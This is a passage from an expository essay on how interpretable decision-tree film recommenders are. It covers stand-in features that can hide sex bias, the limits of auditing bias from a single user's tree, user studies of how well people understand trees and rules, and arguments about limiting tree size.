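One way to look for stand-ins is to remove a feature, regrow the tree and see which feature replaces it. If accuracy hardly changes, the two features carry much the same information, and a reader can learn little about the user from which one the original tree used.

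Stand-ins undermine Shulman and Wolf's claim that users who can read their own trees can check that the model is unbiased toward protected groups. The film trees in their paper contain no tests about users, so a user's sex or ethnic origin could never appear in one, even if the system treated people unequally.

A test on a film's average rating could introduce a sex bias that a reader wouldn't see in the tree, because the test doesn't mention sex. Suppose that 70% of the people who rated a film are men, and that men gave it an average of 3.3 stars while women gave it 4.3. The overall average is 3.6, so the film fails the test "average above 3.7", and a woman with that test in her tree gets a low prediction. If equal numbers of men and women had rated the film, its average would be 3.8 and it would pass.

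Bias could also come from the networks that build the trees. They receive a summary of all the user's ratings, which may reveal the user's sex or age even though neither is an input. Suppose that 60% of women's trees and 20% of men's have a branch that favours romances. The branch may reflect what those women like, or the networks may be applying a general pattern to women who have rated too few items to show their own tastes. One person's tree can't show which is happening, because detecting unequal treatment requires comparing people.

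Testing for bias therefore requires data on many users. Someone who knows which group each user belongs to could compare the prediction errors for men and women, or count how often the system rejects films that each group would have liked. Readable trees would then help by showing which tests in the tree cause the rejections. An individual user can make a more limited check for rules they object to. Shulman and Wolf suggest that users could even edit their rules. The woman in the example could lower her threshold from 3.7 to 3.5, but this would fix only her own recommendations.

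### Experiments with readers

Even without these problems, people may find a tree hard to use. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans and colleagues, 2011) compared trees with decision tables and two kinds of rules. Business students who had never used any of these formats classified cases, checked statements against a model, and judged whether two models were equivalent. They were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with the tables, which they also found easiest to use. Any tree can be rewritten as a table with one row for each leaf, so a tree may not be the clearest way to present its own contents.

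Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, concentrated on trees. They asked 98 questions about small trees, most with 3 to 11 leaves, that sorted animals into classes such as mammals and reptiles. Of the 69 people who took part, 52 answered everything. The share of correct answers depended heavily on the task:

| Task with animals | Similar task with a film recommender | Correct |
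|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | Find a film's predicted rating | 97.6% |
| Check a statement against the tree | Check whether the tree favours old comedies | 96.0% |
| Say what would have to change for an animal to reach another class | Say what would have raised a film's rating | 87.7% |
| Find the unusual property within a class | Notice something odd about a user's taste | 72.8% |

Experts in data mining got 89% of the questions in the last task right, and students only 64%. Spotting the reverse trees was a task of this kind, and the researchers who did it had designed the system. Ordinary users might well miss such a pattern in their own trees. Piltaver and colleagues also chose a subject everyone already understood, animals, so people would probably score lower on less familiar subjects.

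The depth of the leaf people had to reach most affected how long they took and how difficult they found the question. A film that reaches a leaf near the top can therefore be easy to explain even when the tree is large.

Lage and colleagues studied which kinds of complexity slow people down. Participants used sets of rules, rather than trees, to choose meals or medicines for imaginary aliens. Some rule sets introduced new concepts, which were combinations of conditions used as a unit. Each extra rule added about one second to response times, while each new concept added about six. Repeating a term had no clear effect. If trees work similarly, a test of "comedy" will be much easier to use than a test of a constructed quantity, even one with a more accurate label than FacT's burger feature.

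The hardest questions were about whether changing one input would change the result. In the experiment on model size, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer these than to work out the model's output, and they made more mistakes. Lage and colleagues point out that someone would ask such a question to check whether a person of another race or gender would get the same prediction. Their participants were better than average at these tasks, because the researchers kept only 367 of the 900 people they recruited, excluding the rest mainly for failing the practice questions.

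Understanding a model doesn't necessarily help people notice its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its predictions. Those who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output. However, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions, even though following them more closely would have made their own estimates more accurate.

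The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the model's formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't. In a later experiment, the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual layout, and the difference almost disappeared. They concluded that the model's details had probably distracted people from the apartment.

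Something similar could happen with a recommender. A reader busy checking that a film's average of 4.9 is above 3.7 may not notice that the average comes from only two ratings. A warning about this beside the prediction might help more than a clearer tree.

People also make assumptions about what an explanation doesn't mention. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants answered questions about information that an explanation gave and information it left unspecified. On the unspecified information, they were significantly more likely to be right when the model was a logistic regression than when it was a decision tree. Stand-in features are therefore a practical concern, because the conclusions readers draw from what a tree leaves out are often wrong.

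### Limiting the size

Lipton argues that no type of model is inherently interpretable, because any type can become too large to follow. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can take in the whole model and work through its calculations in a reasonable time. Trees complicate this definition because their total size can grow much faster than the length of a path. A full tree with three levels of tests has 7 tests and 8 leaves. One with ten levels has 1,023 tests and 1,024 leaves, although each film still goes through only ten tests.

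Lipton concludes that a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. A network with four inputs, three hidden units and one output has only 19 adjustable numbers. But nearly all of those numbers can affect every prediction, while a reader checking a single film in the ten-level tree needs to follow only ten tests. Which model is more transparent therefore depends on whether the reader wants to understand one prediction or the whole model.

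Defenders of trees reply that designers can limit their size. *Interpretable Machine Learning* accepts that deep trees are not interpretable but notes that pruning can shorten them. Limiting size may not reduce accuracy. In *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023), CART trees with up to 20 levels were less accurate than trees with up to four, and the deeper trees' explanations were much longer than the five to nine items suggested as the limit of human understanding. This was an early test without pruning, and pruning might have improved the deeper trees. Small trees can also be accurate on suitable data. *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (2023) describes a tree for health data with 19 leaves and an accuracy of 90.9%.

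Shulman and Wolf's standard trees have three levels, so a user has at most seven tests to read. This limit is less helpful to someone checking the whole system, because 943 users with seven tests each could have 6,601 tests in total.

Limiting a tree's size also makes stand-ins more likely. A tree with only seven tests will leave out many features that matter to a user, and the ones it includes will partly represent the others. Designers could make the tree less misleading without making it deeper by listing, beside each test, any other features that would have split the films almost as well.
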